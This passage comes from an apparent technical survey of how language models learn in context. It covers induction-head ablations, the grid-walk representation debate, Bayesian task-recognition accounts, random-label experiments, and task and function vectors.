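| Changed architecture | Made induction heads easier to form | Mostly small models |
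| Ablation | Removed heads one at a time | Small models only |
| Abstract behaviour | Found heads that copy random text and also do harder matching | Examples from a 13-billion-parameter model |
| Mechanism | Worked out the circuit from the weights | Small models without MLPs |
| Extrapolation | Argued that large models' training curves look like small models' | Large models |

The architecture experiment is clever. The researchers let each head mix the key of every token with the key of the token before it:

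$$k_j \leftarrow \sigma(\alpha)\,k_j + (1-\sigma(\alpha))\,k_{j-1}$$

Here σ(α) is a number between 0 and 1 that the model learns. This replaces the previous-token head, so one layer should be enough for induction. One-layer models did develop the in-context learning they had lacked, and two-layer models developed it earlier than usual.

Ablation gave the strongest evidence. When the researchers removed the induction heads from small models without MLPs, almost all of the token-loss difference disappeared. They considered the evidence strong and causal for these models, but weaker for small models with MLPs. They didn't run ablations on their full-scale models because the compute required grows faster than model size, since a bigger model has more heads to remove and each run takes more compute. For large models, the claim that induction heads account for most in-context learning therefore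 rests mainly on correlation.

Other mechanisms could have formed during the same window. Olsson and colleagues thought the most plausible alternative was that many kinds of heads that build on earlier heads appear together, and that the other kinds matter more in large models. Later work gives this some support. Minegishi and colleagues (2025) reported in *Beyond Induction Heads* that several circuits emerge in separate phases when a model has to infer a task from examples instead of copying. In *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying*, Sahin, Feucht and colleagues (2026) also question whether the coincidence in timing shows that induction circuits underlie every kind of in-context learning.

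A bigger problem is that the measure itself can't capture what makes large models better at few-shot tasks. After the jump, the token-loss difference was about 0.4 nats for both a two-layer model and a 13-billion-parameter one. Larger models did predict better, but they gained most of their advantage within the first ten tokens of a text.

### Removing induction heads from larger models

Crosbie and Shutova (2024), in *Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism for Pattern Matching in In-context Learning*, measured few-shot accuracy in Llama-3-8B, which has 1,024 attention heads, and InternLM2-20B, which has 2,304. In each model, they mean-ablated the 1% or 3% of heads that scored highest on repeated random tokens. As a control, they ablated the same number of randomly chosen heads in the same layers.

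Some of their tasks used strings of letters. The model had to label strings such as "X H X H" as "Foo" because they repeat, and random strings as "Bar". Others used pairs of words, with a fruit and an animal labelled "Foo", for example, and a piece of furniture and a profession labelled "Bar". These are the results for Llama-3-8B with ten demonstrations, where guessing would score about 50%:

| Change to the model | Repeated letters | Word pairs |
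|---|---|---|
| None | 91.3% | 99.4% |
| Top 1% of induction heads removed | 59.7% | 96.2% |
| Random 1% removed | 85.9% | 99.3% |
| Top 3% of induction heads removed | 51.5% | 69.4% |
| Random 3% removed | 79.7% | 98.3% |

The letter result is more dramatic but harder to interpret. "X H X H" is a repeated sequence, so an induction head could be detecting the repetition. Removing it might stop the model from recognising the pattern without affecting its ability to learn labels. The word pairs are clearer evidence because they contain no repetition. Crosbie and Shutova also ensured that the model couldn't succeed by matching a single word. For example, if the query was "mango shark", no demonstration contained "mango monkey". On this task, removing about ten heads had little effect, but removing about thirty lowered performance by 30 percentage points.

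InternLM2-20B was less sensitive to the removal of induction heads. Removing the top 1% lowered its score on repeated letters from 88.1% to 73.4%, and removing 3% made almost no further difference.

The researchers also tested ordinary language tasks, comparing accuracy with ten demonstrations to accuracy with none. When classifying sentences as subjective or objective, Llama-3-8B lost 63.8% of the benefit of demonstrations without the top 1% of induction heads, and 11.8% without random heads. On film reviews, it did worse with ten demonstrations than with none. In hate speech detection, however, removing induction heads did no more damage than removing random heads.

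A head might matter for reasons unrelated to induction. To check, Crosbie and Shutova left the heads in place and blocked only the attention that the induction rule predicts, from each token to the tokens that had followed similar ones. In Llama-3-8B, doing this to the top 1% of heads did nearly as much damage as removing them. With the top 3%, accuracy on the word pairs fell to 82.2% when the attention was blocked and 69.4% when the heads were removed. In InternLM2-20B, blocking usually did more damage than removal. This can happen because attention weights always add up to one, so a blocked head has to attend somewhere else and may copy the wrong thing.

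These experiments show that the two models need induction heads for many few-shot tasks, but they can't show that induction heads are sufficient, as Crosbie and Shutova acknowledge. In *Reading Without a Reader*, removing the MLP in the top induction head's layer damaged copying at least as much as removing the head itself. *A Circuit for Predicting Hierarchical Structure In-Context in Large Language Models* (Saanum, Demircan and colleagues, 2025) cites later work that attributes in-context learning partly to a different group, function vector heads.

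### Longer prefixes and looser matches

The basic circuit fails when a token has had several successors and only the context shows which one comes next. Saanum and colleagues built sequences to create this problem. For example, three chunks, "a b c", "b c a" and "c b a", might repeat in random order. In the second chunk "c" leads to "a", but in the third it leads to "b". A head that matches only on "c" would split its attention between "a" and "b". They also made harder sequences, in which groups of chunks repeat as well.

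Qwen2.5 models with 0.5, 1.5 and 3 billion parameters all learned to predict these sequences from the prompt. Without their induction heads, the two smaller models performed at chance and the largest did much worse. Induction heads in early layers attended to successors from any chunk, as the basic circuit predicts. Some in later layers came to attend more to the successor from the right kind of chunk as the prompt went on.

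The later heads seem to rely on longer marks. A previous-token head copies to each position whatever the position before it contains, which by the middle of the model can include marks left by earlier heads. A chain of these heads can therefore give each position information about several tokens before it. To test this, the researchers removed one such head from layer 13 of the 1.5-billion-parameter model. An induction head in the next layer still attended mostly to successors, but it almost completely lost its preference for the right chunk. This is still pattern matching by the definition used so far, but it matches a longer stretch of text.

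Some induction heads also match words that are related but not identical. Olsson and colleagues found a head in their 13-billion-parameter model that scored highly on copying random tokens and also helped to translate between English, French and German. When translating, it attended to the next word to be translated in the earlier text. Another head worked on lines such as "April fish" and "grey bird", each followed by a number for its type (month and animal, or colour and animal). For "January bird", it attended mainly to the label of "April fish", although "grey bird" shares a word with the query. On a range of similar problems, about 65% of its attention went to the correct positions. These examples show that one head can do both exact and looser matching, but Olsson and colleagues picked them by hand and didn't work out how the looser matching happens.

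Crosbie and Shutova saw something similar in the word-pair task. When an induction head in Llama-3-8B processed "grape", it attended to words that had followed other fruits.

An induction head may copy an answer that another part of the model has worked out. Saanum and colleagues also tried 32 natural prompts. In one, the writer has seen the Alamo in San Antonio and the Golden Gate Bridge in San Francisco, and the prompt ends with them saying that after seeing the Alamo they realised how much they liked "San". An induction head in a late layer attended more to "Antonio" than to "Francisco", while one in an early layer split its attention about equally. The late head could have been matching a longer stretch of text, since the Alamo comes up near "Antonio" earlier in the prompt. But another prompt mentions David Chen and David Lee and asks for the one whose last name has three letters, and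 no earlier text resembles that clue. If a late head attends to "Lee", some other part of the model must already have worked out the answer, by almost any process, and the head only copies it.

### The grid walk

The opposite mistake is to infer an elaborate mechanism where copying would explain the result. Park, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *ICLR*, assigned unrelated words such as "apple", "bird" and "sand" to the squares of a grid. They then listed the words visited on a random walk that moved one square up, down, left or right at each step. The prompt contained only this list. Llama-3.1-8B had to predict the next word, and they measured its accuracy as the total probability it gave to the words adjacent to the current one on the grid. On a 4 × 4 grid, accuracy reached about 0.90 after roughly 1,000 words.

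The researchers averaged the model's residual stream over recent occurrences of each word and plotted the averages along the two directions in which they varied most. Surprisingly, with enough context, the points in a late layer formed a grid, with neighbouring words next to each other. Rings and hexagonal grids appeared in the same way.

To follow this over the length of the prompt, Park and colleagues used a quantity called Dirichlet energy:

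$$E = \sum_{i,j} A_{ij}\,\lVert h_i - h_j \rVert^2$$

Here $h_i$ is the average vector for word *i*, and $A_{ij}$ is 1 if words *i* and *j* are neighbours and 0 otherwise. The energy is low when neighbours have similar vectors. The energy reached its minimum shortly before accuracy began to climb quickly. The researchers concluded that the model first learns the structure, and that the new arrangement of its representations lets it predict the next word.

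They did consider copying. Their simplest baseline scores 1 if the current word has already appeared and 0 otherwise, so for *n* words and a prompt of length *l* its expected accuracy is

$$1 - \left(\frac{n-1}{n}\right)^{l}$$

With 25 words, this gives 98% after 100 steps. The model improved much more slowly and in two phases, so neither this curve nor a version that needed two sightings fit. But this rules out only a copier that becomes perfect after one or two sightings. Real induction heads compete with the model's other predictions, and split their attention when a word has several successors. *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* (2026) is more cautious, using its own copying baselines on this task only to mark when copying becomes possible.

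### Is the grid a by-product?

Arditi (2026), in *In-context learning of representations can be explained by induction circuits*, noticed that the task doesn't require a grid at all. Any word that followed "apple" earlier in the walk must be a neighbour of "apple", so a model that copies an earlier successor is always right. He ranked the heads of Llama-3.1-8B by induction score and by a similar score for previous-token heads, then set the outputs of the top ones to zero:

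| Heads removed | Approximate accuracy | Grid in the representations |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.90 | Visible |
| 32 random heads | 0.85 | Not reported |
| Top 4 induction heads | 0.60 | Not reported |
| Top 32 induction heads | 0.40 | Visible |
| Top 2 previous-token heads | Below 0.60 | Not reported |
| Top 32 previous-token heads | 0.30 | Disrupted |

Without the top 32 induction heads, the model still had its grid but lost more than half its accuracy, so the grid alone is not enough for good predictions. Accuracy still rose with more context, so the model was still learning from the walk in some other way, possibly through weaker induction heads outside the top 32. Without the top previous-token heads, accuracy stopped rising with more context.

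Arditi also has an explanation for the grid itself. A previous-token head adds information about the last word to the current one, and in a random walk the last word is always a neighbour. Averaged over many occurrences, each word's vector becomes a mixture of itself and its neighbours. He gave 16 words random vectors $e_i$ and mixed them once:

$$\tilde e_i = e_i + \frac{1}{|N(i)|}\sum_{j \in N(i)} e_j$$

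where *N(i)* is the set of neighbours of word *i*. A plot of the random vectors showed no structure, but a plot of the mixed ones showed a clear 4 × 4 grid. The arithmetic explains why. Two adjacent words in the middle of the grid each contain a quarter of the other, which gives them a cosine similarity of about 0.4 (1 would mean that they point the same way). Two middle words that touch diagonally share two neighbours and get about 0.1. Words more than two steps apart share nothing and get about 0.

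This result shows only that mixing *could* produce the grid. Real heads transform the information they move, and many layers follow. Arditi also points out that previous-token heads work from the start of the prompt, while the grid becomes clear only after many words, a delay that simple mixing doesn't explain.

*In context learning representations, byproduct or mechanism?* (Ransome, 2026) argued that the grid does contribute to the predictions. Removing a three-dimensional subspace that contained it lowered accuracy from 89.4% to 69.5%, while removing a random subspace of the same size had no effect. Removing the top 32 copying heads alone lowered accuracy to 28%, and removing the subspace as well lowered it to 20%, barely above the 18.8% expected by chance.

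So the model uses something in that subspace, but it may not be using it as a map. The subspace consists of the directions that best separate these particular words and their neighbours. An induction head needs the same information to recognise the current word and match it to a mark, so deleting those directions would impair even a model that only copies. The random subspace is also a weak control, since three random directions out of 4,096 are unlikely to contain much information about the words.

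### Two graphs in one prompt

In *Belief or Circuitry?*, Kowalyshyn, Duggan and colleagues (2026) mixed walks on a grid with walks on a ring. When both used the same 16 words in equal amounts, the two shapes appeared in separate directions of the model's representations. They argue that copying local transitions would have blended the shapes. One could check this by running the neighbour-mixing model on two graphs at once.

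They also found that the model needed more context to settle on the grid than on the ring, and interpreted this as a preference for simpler structures, which they say copying can't produce. But copying might also explain the difference, because the grid has 24 edges and the ring has 16. A copier would have more transitions to collect on the grid, and would have to split its attention among up to four successors instead of two.

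In one experiment, Kowalyshyn and colleagues used activation patching to move the final position's activation from a run on a grid walk into a run on a ring walk that ended on the same word. At layer 30 of 32, this transferred 98.7% of the preference for grid neighbours. It also raised the scores of neighbours that had never appeared next to that word in the ring walk, which the researchers count as evidence against the model replaying observed transitions. But the grid walk was 1,400 tokens long and almost certainly included those pairs, so the patched activation could have carried successors that the model had already copied into it. The researchers conclude that copying and a representation of the structure work together, and their results are compatible with this but don't require it.

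High accuracy on the walk doesn't show that a model uses the grid, because the right answer has usually followed the current word earlier in the walk and could be copied. A better test requires the model to use the grid to work out a relation that the walk doesn't contain. In *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context*, Lepori, Linzen and colleagues (2026) gave four open models a walk followed by examples of a rule, such as "go two squares down". The two words in each example are never adjacent in the walk, so copying a word that followed the current one gives the wrong answer.

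The models' representations reflected the grid, but the models mostly failed to use it. Their best results with the two-step rule were about 40%, on the 4 × 4 grid, where a model could score 33% by guessing. Only eight pairs of words fit the rule on a grid of this size, and the prompt showed six of them, so a model could guess among the three words not yet used in the examples or the query. When the prompt listed each word's coordinates outright, some models scored above 75%, so the rule wasn't the main obstacle. Leading closed models that reason in writing before they answer did better, but still not reliably.

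## Do the examples teach a task or only identify a known one?

Demonstrations sometimes only identify a task the model can already do, as in the prompt for translating "dog" into German. Some researchers think most few-shot prompts work this way, including many that, unlike that one, contain the answer. For example, a model trained on millions of film reviews can probably already distinguish positive reviews from negative ones, so the demonstrations may only have to show that the task is to classify sentiment.

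### Averaging over known tasks

Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021) formalized this idea in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*. A Wikipedia biography usually goes from a name to a nationality to an occupation, so a model that recognizes a biography can better predict the next word. Training therefore rewards the model for inferring the hidden "concept" behind a document. A list such as "Albert Einstein was German", "Mahatma Gandhi was Indian", "Marie Curie was" is not a biography, but it fits the same concept, and GPT-3's most likely next word is "Polish".

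For a finite list of known tasks *t* and a set of demonstrations *D*, the prediction is

$$P(y \mid x_q, D) = \sum_t P(t \mid D, x_q)\, P(y \mid x_q, t)$$

The model averages the answers that the known tasks would give. Each task's weight is proportional to how common the task was in training, multiplied by how probable the task makes the prompt.

For example, suppose a model knows two tasks that involve film reviews, judging sentiment and naming the genre. The sentiment task produces the right label 90% of the time and the wrong one 10% of the time. The genre task produces words like "comedy", and produces "positive" and "negative" only 1% of the time each. Before any demonstrations, genre has 90% of the weight. The query is a favourable review, and all of these numbers are invented:

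| Demonstrations | Weight on sentiment | Probability of "positive" |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10% | 10% |
| Two with right labels | 99.9% | 90% |
| One right, one wrong | 99% | 89% |
| Two with wrong labels | 92% | 83% |

Wrong labels work nearly as well as right ones here, because the genre task would hardly ever produce the word "negative" at all.

A third task, reversed sentiment, can be added with a hundredth of the initial weight of ordinary sentiment. Each wrong label makes it nine times more likely relative to ordinary sentiment, so after three wrong labels in a row it is the more likely of the two. With random labels, the right and wrong ones cancel out and reversed sentiment stays much less likely. The same formula can therefore describe a model that ignores random labels but follows reversed ones, as larger models partly do.

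The formula has the same form as Ozelim and Zenil's, which also averages over hypotheses according to how well they fit. But Ozelim and Zenil's hypotheses include every short program, while Xie and colleagues' include only concepts from training. Averaging therefore doesn't by itself make a process recognition rather than learning. If the hypotheses included mappings that nobody had ever written down, most people would call picking one of them learning.

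Xie and colleagues also proved that the right concept wins under certain conditions. Relative to the right concept θ*, the evidence for another concept θ after *n* demonstrations is

$$\exp\big(n \cdot r_n(\theta)\big), \qquad r_n(\theta) = \frac{1}{n}\log\frac{P(D, x_q \mid \theta)}{P(D, x_q \mid \theta^*)}$$

If $r_n$ settles at a negative value, this shrinks exponentially as the prompt grows. But prompts join demonstrations in ways that normal text does not. A normal biography would not jump from "German" to "Mahatma Gandhi", and these odd joins can mislead the model about the concept. The proof requires each demonstration to provide more evidence about the concept than the joins remove, which is easier when demonstrations are longer.

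This result concerns an unlimited number of demonstrations, but Wies, Levine and Shashua (2023) proved in *The Learnability of In-Context Learning* that a moderate number is enough, for a wider range of training mixtures. They concluded that in-context learning in this setting is more about identifying a task than learning it. Both proofs, however, assume that the prompt's task was part of the training mixture. They show that recognition would be enough for known tasks, but they don't show that recognition is all real models do.

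Xie and colleagues tested their theory on a small artificial dataset with five concepts. Transformers trained on it got better with more and longer demonstrations, but failed on prompts from five new concepts. This looks like pure recognition, though five concepts are very few to learn from.

The number of training tasks mattered a lot in a similar setting. Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026), in *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, trained two-layer transformers on sequences from a fixed set of Markov chains, random processes in which the next state depends only on the current one. With few chains, the network identified which chain had produced the sequence and used transition probabilities stored in its weights. With more than about 94, it developed an induction head that estimated the probabilities from the prompt, a method that also worked on new chains. But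 with between about 94 and an estimated 7,000 chains, the network eventually switched from the induction head to recognising stored chains.

### Random labels

The best-known evidence for recognition comes from Min, Lyu and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations*. They replaced every label in the demonstrations with one drawn at random from the task's label set. They tested six models, from 774 million parameters to GPT-3's 175 billion, on up to 26 datasets with 16 demonstrations per prompt. Random labels lowered scores by only 0 to 5 points, averaging 2.6 on classification and 1.7 on multiple-choice questions.

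Other changes lowered scores more. Replacing the inputs with random sentences from an unrelated source lowered them by 3 to 16 points in most cases. Replacing the labels with random English words lowered them by 5 to 16 points under the usual way of scoring. When the researchers removed the labels, or kept only the labels, the models did no better than with no demonstrations. The models seemed to need the demonstrations to show the kind of input, the possible answers and the layout of the prompt, but not which answer went with which input.

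Min and colleagues concluded that these models "do not learn new tasks at test time" if learning means capturing the link between inputs and labels. In a broader sense, they wrote, the models do learn, since they adapt to the inputs, labels and format. Their averages hide some large effects. GPT-J lost nearly 14 points on a set of sentences from financial news, and nearly 10 points on average across five classification tasks when every label was wrong.

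The small drop in accuracy is a real finding about these models and tasks, but it doesn't imply that the models learn nothing from the labels. In *In-Context Learning Learns Label Relationships but Is Not Conventional Learning*, Kossen, Gal and Rainforth measured the probability that a model gave to the correct label, as well as whether that label came first. They tested seven models from the LLaMa-2 and Falcon families with as many demonstrations as would fit. When a model could do the task at all, random labels almost always made it worse. On the SST-2 film reviews, LLaMa-2-70B's average log-likelihood fell by 0.51, so the correct label typically got about 60% as much probability as it did with correctly labelled demonstrations.

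The earlier example shows how accuracy can fail to reveal this. Suppose the model's possible tasks also include one in which labels are coin flips, again with a hundredth of sentiment's initial weight. After 16 demonstrations, half of them with wrong labels, the coin-flip task has 97% of the weight. The probability of "positive" for a favourable review falls from 90% to 51%. Because "positive" is still the top answer, accuracy doesn't change, even though the model has learned that the labels are uninformative.

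Kossen and colleagues suggest further reasons why Min and colleagues found that random labels had so little effect. Random labels do more harm as prompts get longer, and Min and colleagues mostly used 16 demonstrations. Random labels also affect larger models more strongly, and only one of the models Min and colleagues tested had more than 20 billion parameters. On some datasets, the models may also have been close to guessing already, so random labels could not lower their accuracy much. *Unveiling In-Context Learning* (2024) likewise found no significant effect of random labels on an emotion classification task, but it used only six demonstrations.

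Lin and Lee (2024), in *Dual Operating Modes of In-Context Learning*, predicted that prompts with random labels would help up to a point and then hurt. They found this pattern in Mistral 7B, Mixtral, Llama 2 and GPT-4. In their mathematical model, the training tasks form groups, such as lines with slopes near 1 and lines with slopes near −1. A few demonstrations mainly change the weights of the groups, which Lin and Lee call task retrieval. More demonstrations also move the estimate within a group, say from a slope of 1 to a slope of 1.3, which they call task learning. Both come from the same Bayesian calculation, so on this account a model can learn a task without a separate learning mechanism, as long as it has enough examples to move away from what was typical in training.

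Kossen and colleagues also tested models on a task whose labels no model could have known, identifying which of two co-authors of the paper had written a private message. All but one of the models did better than chance, so they must have learned something new from the demonstrations. That need not have been a rule, because a model could give each new message the label of the demonstrations most similar to it.

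Another experiment by Kossen and colleagues counts against the Bayesian formula itself. Under the formula, the order of the demonstrations shouldn't matter if each is drawn independently from one fixed task. They gave models equal numbers of demonstrations with ordinary and reversed labels, with the ordinary ones first, the reversed ones first, or the two alternating. The models' predictions leaned towards whichever kind came later. One could make the formula fit this result by letting the task change partway through a prompt, which is reasonable for real text, but then the model is doing more than identifying one task.

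### Separating recognition from learning

A prompt with ordinary labels lets a model use both its knowledge and the demonstrations. Pan, Gao and colleagues (2023), in *What In-Context Learning "Learns" In-Context*, separated the two by changing the labels:

| Setting | Labels in the demonstrations | What it is meant to measure |
|---|---|---|
| Gold | Correct | Recognition and learning |
| Random | Drawn at random from the real labels | Recognition |
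| Abstract | Numbers, letters or symbols, used consistently | Learning |

In the abstract setting, they also removed any wording that described the task. They reassigned "0" and "1" to the classes for every prompt, because even these numbers carry some meaning from training ("0" tends to suggest "negative").

Pan and colleagues define recognition as using the inputs and labels without the pairing between them. A model that does only this satisfies

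$$P\big(y \mid x_q, \{(x_i, y_i)\}\big) = P\big(y \mid x_q, \{x_i\}, \{y_i\}\big)$$

If a model only identifies a task it already knows, shuffling the labels among the demonstrations would not change its answer. The experiments covered GPT-3 models with 350 million to 175 billion parameters, LLaMA models with 7 to 65 billion and OPT models with 350 million to 66 billion, on 16 classification datasets.

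Performance with random labels improved little with larger models or more demonstrations. The smallest GPT-3 model was already about 10 points above chance with eight demonstrations, and the smallest OPT model was about 5 points above. Performance with abstract labels started lower but rose with model size and the number of demonstrations, although small models gained almost nothing from extra demonstrations. With 32 demonstrations, the largest models did much better with abstract labels than with random ones. The largest GPT-3 and OPT models needed only 16 demonstrations with abstract labels to match their performance with correct labels.

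This was an important correction to Min and colleagues, because it showed that the gap between correct and random labels grows with size. But neither setting isolates what it is meant to. Random labels still carry information, and a model that uses them will become less sure of its answers. A flat curve could therefore mean that recognition doesn't improve with size, or that it improves but larger models are also more influenced by the misleading labels.

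A bigger problem with the abstract setting is that the model has to learn that "0" means a good review, but not what a good review is. The results fit this reading, since performance rose less steeply on natural language inference, where the model must judge whether one sentence follows from another, than on sentiment. Pan and colleagues acknowledge that a model might map the demonstrations back to concepts from training, and that this could count as an advanced form of recognition. A model could also combine several known tasks, as the structured task hypothesis proposes. A pattern matcher that compares meanings would pass the test too, as it did with "foo" and "bar". Task learning in Pan and colleagues' sense is therefore much weaker than procedure learning.

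### Do the two abilities compete?

Wang, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *Investigating the Pre-Training Dynamics of In-Context Learning*, applied the same settings to checkpoints of models including the Pythia family, MiniCPM-2B, Amber-7B and OLMo-7B. They took 16 evenly spaced checkpoints of each model plus the final one, and used accuracy with random labels to measure recognition and accuracy with abstract labels to measure learning. They counted it as competition when one accuracy rose and the other fell between two checkpoints, and each changed by more than one percentage point. They defined the intensity of competition as the size of the fall divided by that of the rise.

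The two abilities competed in every model examined, and in some models they did so for more than half of the training intervals. But two scores that moved at random would also go in opposite directions about half the time. The competition also did no obvious harm during training, since accuracy with ordinary labels rose in 78% of the cases where the abilities competed for MiniCPM-2B and 57% for Amber-7B.

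Models with more intense competition tended to have lower final accuracy, with a correlation of −0.591. This is weak evidence because there were only eight models, so a correlation would have to reach about −0.71 to be significant at the 5% level. Model size could also explain the correlation, since the larger Pythia models mostly had less intense competition, and larger models tend to be more accurate anyway. Wang and colleagues suggest that larger models have room to give each ability its own neurons, but they didn't look for such neurons.

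There is better evidence of competition in the small networks trained on Markov chains, because Gibson and colleagues intervened in the training. When they slowed only the induction head's learning, without changing the architecture, the network needed about twice as many chains before it generalised. In a second experiment, they made memorising easier by giving part of the network the identity of the current chain, and the number of chains needed rose about tenfold. Gibson and colleagues explain this as a race between circuits. Whichever circuit predicts better early on gets a larger share of the output and therefore more of the training signal, leaving less for the other, so a small early lead can decide the result even if the slower circuit would have been better in the end.

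It isn't clear how far this applies to language models. In their network, recognition and generalisation were alternatives that gave different answers on new chains. But a language model reading film reviews with abstract labels can recognise that the inputs are reviews while learning what the labels mean.

### Recognition heads and learning heads

Researchers also mean different things by "recognition". Wang and colleagues use it to mean identifying the whole task and then using knowledge from training to do it, while Yang, Cho and Inoue (2025), in *Localizing Task Recognition and Task Learning in In-Context Learning*, use it to mean finding the set of possible labels. A model that answers "positive" to every review has perfect recognition by Yang and colleagues' measure, because "positive" is one of the labels, but does no better than chance by Wang and colleagues' measure.

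Kim (2025), in *Task Schema and Binding*, draws another distinction, between the type of task (people and their favourite foods, say) and the individual pairs (Tim and pizza). Kim moved activations between prompts in nine models and reported that the type transferred completely but the pairs only 62% of the time. The comparison is shaky because the two experiments patched different parts of the model and used different measures of success. *Beyond Prediction* (2026) divides a task into finer components and examines which of them a model recovers from the demonstrations.

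Yang and colleagues looked for the attention heads responsible for task recognition and task learning. Their method relies on the last step of a transformer, which computes each token's logit as the dot product of the token's "unembedding" vector with the final residual stream. If the labels are "positive" and "negative", their two vectors define a plane, and a head's output that lies in this plane affects the labels' logits. With more labels, the vectors define a space with more dimensions.

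The recognition score of a head is the length of the part of its output *a* that lies in this space:

$$\text{recognition} = \lVert \mathrm{Proj}_{Y}\, a \rVert$$

Here *Y* is the set of labels. The learning score measures how much the head favours the correct label *y\** over the others, divided by the recognition score:

$$\text{learning} = \frac{\text{average over wrong labels } y' \text{ of } \; a \cdot (u_{y^*} - u_{y'})}{\lVert \mathrm{Proj}_{Y}\, a \rVert}$$

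where $u_y$ is the unembedding vector of label *y*. Suppose, in a model with only three dimensions, that the vector for "positive" is (1, 0, 0), the vector for "negative" is (0, 1, 0), and the correct answer is "positive". Three possible heads would get these scores:

| Output of the head | Recognition score | Learning score |
|---|---|---|
| (2, 2, 1) | 2.83 | 0 |
| (1, −1, 5) | 1.41 | 1.41 |
| (0.01, −0.01, 5) | 0.014 | 1.41 |

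The first head raises both labels equally, so it helps the model answer with a label but not choose between them. The second raises one label relative to the other. The third barely affects either label but gets the same learning score as the second, because the division cancels out the size of the effect. A high learning score therefore doesn't guarantee that a head matters, so ablation is needed to check.

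The researchers studied six models with 3 to 34 billion parameters, from the Llama 3, Qwen and Yi families, using seven classification datasets and eight demonstrations per prompt. Most of the detailed results are for Llama-3-8B, where they ablated the top 3% of heads of each kind, about 30 heads. Removing the recognition heads reduced the share of answers that were valid labels from nearly 100% to about 20%, and accuracy fell sharply too. Removing the learning heads lowered accuracy by about 30% but the share of valid labels by only about 10%, so the model still usually answered with a valid label, but often the wrong one.

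Removing the two kinds of heads also had different effects when the prompts were altered. When the researchers scrambled the letters of the demonstration texts, so that the model could learn nothing from the pairs, removing the learning heads made little difference, but removing the recognition heads still severely reduced performance. When they instead replaced the labels with arbitrary tokens such as "0" and "1", the effects were reversed.

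The second result is a little puzzling. Yang and colleagues also found that recognition heads overlap strongly across datasets with different labels, and they describe these heads as a general foundation for recognising labels. If so, we would expect the model to need the same heads for "0" and "1".

To see what the heads contribute, the researchers took the heads' outputs from prompts with demonstrations and added them to the residual stream on prompts without any. The recognition heads' outputs raised accuracy to about the level that demonstrations achieve, while the learning heads' outputs helped less. So on these datasets, the model mainly needed demonstrations to identify which words to answer with. When the task was to write a short positive or negative film review, which has no fixed set of labels, another language model rated the reviews higher with the learning heads' outputs than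 with the recognition heads' outputs.

The heads' effects on the hidden state match their scores. Adding the recognition heads' outputs turned the hidden state towards the space of the labels. Adding the learning heads' outputs barely moved it closer to that space, but rotated it within the space towards the correct label. The researchers chose the heads for having outputs in those directions, so this result partly follows from the selection. The ablations and the changes in accuracy are more independent evidence.

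"Learning head" may still be a misleading name, because any head that pushes towards the correct label gets a high score, whether it relies on the demonstrations or on the model's prior knowledge of reviews. The top learning heads attend mostly to the query, while the recognition heads attend more to the demonstration labels. A head could raise "positive" in response to "I like this movie" without having learned anything from the prompt. The scrambled texts are evidence against this, because the query was still readable and such a head should have remained useful. But a head could also classify the query while other heads find the matching label, which would explain why the model depends on it even when the labels are "0" and "1".

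Induction heads seem to contribute mostly to task recognition. The top 10% of induction heads ranked on average at about the top 20% for recognition, but only around the top 50% for learning, as expected of a random head. Removing them, much like removing recognition heads, stopped the model from giving valid labels. This suggests that an induction head on these prompts attends to the earlier labels and makes all of them more likely, rather than finding the most similar example and copying its label.

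That interpretation doesn't fit all of the earlier evidence. When Crosbie and Shutova removed the top 3% of induction heads from the same model, it still labelled more than two thirds of the word pairs correctly, so it must have given a valid label at least that often. The labels, "Foo" and "Bar", were meaningless. Induction heads might do more matching when the labels are unfamiliar and more recognition when the labels are ordinary words. Measuring both of Yang and colleagues' scores on the Foo and Bar prompts would test this directly.

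## Does the model form a representation of the task that works without the examples?

Two groups found in 2023, before Yang and colleagues, that activations from a few-shot prompt can make a model do the task on a prompt without demonstrations. Both groups read a vector out of the model while it processed a few-shot prompt, inserted it while the model processed a prompt that contained only the query, and checked whether the model did the task. If it does, the model must have compressed the demonstrations into a representation that works without them.

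### Task vectors

Hendel, Geva and Globerson (2023), in *In-Context Learning Creates Task Vectors*, used the simpler method. One of their prompts gives the colours of foods:

```
Apple -> Red
Lime -> Green
Plum ->
```

The researchers ran the model on the prompt with examples, which ends in the dummy query "Plum ->", and saved the residual stream at the last arrow after one of the middle layers. This saved state is the task vector. They then gave the model the bare prompt "Corn ->" and replaced the state at its arrow, in the same layer, with the task vector. If the transfer works, the model answers "Yellow".

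The result is informative largely because the original prompt ended with a dummy query. If it had ended with "Corn" instead, the model might have already worked out "Yellow" by the middle layers, and the vector would simply transfer that answer.

The experiments covered 18 tasks, including translation, plurals and capitals, on seven models with 2.8 to 30 billion parameters. Task vectors preserved about 80–90% of the accuracy of ordinary few-shot prompts, while prompts with neither examples nor a vector reached only 10–20%.

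They also inserted vectors into prompts that demonstrated a different task. When the demonstrations turned verbs into the past tense and the vector was for "-ing" forms, the model gave the "-ing" form 95% of the time. When the demonstrations picked the last item of a list and the vector was for picking the first, the model picked the first 78% of the time. Inserting a vector overwrites the state, which also deletes what earlier layers had gathered from the demonstrations. Later layers could still have used the demonstrations again, but mostly they didn't.

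### Function vectors

A task vector is a copy of everything at one position, relevant or not. Todd, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, built a more selective one from a few attention heads. Here is how their method works for naming a country's capital:

1. Run the model on many prompts such as "Peru -> Lima, Kenya -> Nairobi, Japan ->", with different countries each time, and average each head's output at the last position.
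2. Shuffle the labels, so that Peru goes with Nairobi and Kenya with Lima. The model now usually gives "Tokyo" a lower probability.
3. Run the shuffled prompt again, replacing the output of one head with its average from step 1, and measure how much the probability of "Tokyo" recovers.
4. Do this for every head, on many prompts and tasks, and pick the heads with the highest average recovery.
5. Add up those heads' averages from step 1. The sum is the function vector for this task.
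6. Add it to the residual stream at the last position of a bare prompt, about a third of the way through the layers.

If $\bar a_h^{\,t}$ is the average output of head *h* on task *t*, $\tilde p$ is a shuffled prompt and *y* is its correct answer, then the score of the head and the function vector are

$$\text{score}(h) = \operatorname*{mean}_{t,\,\tilde p}\Big[P(y \mid \tilde p,\; a_h := \bar a_h^{\,t}) - P(y \mid \tilde p)\Big], \qquad v_t = \sum_{h\, \in\, \text{top heads}} \bar a_h^{\,t}$$

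If the replacement raises the probability of "Tokyo" on a shuffled prompt from 30% to 38% (invented numbers), the head scores 0.08 on that prompt. The same heads are used for every task, and only their averages differ.

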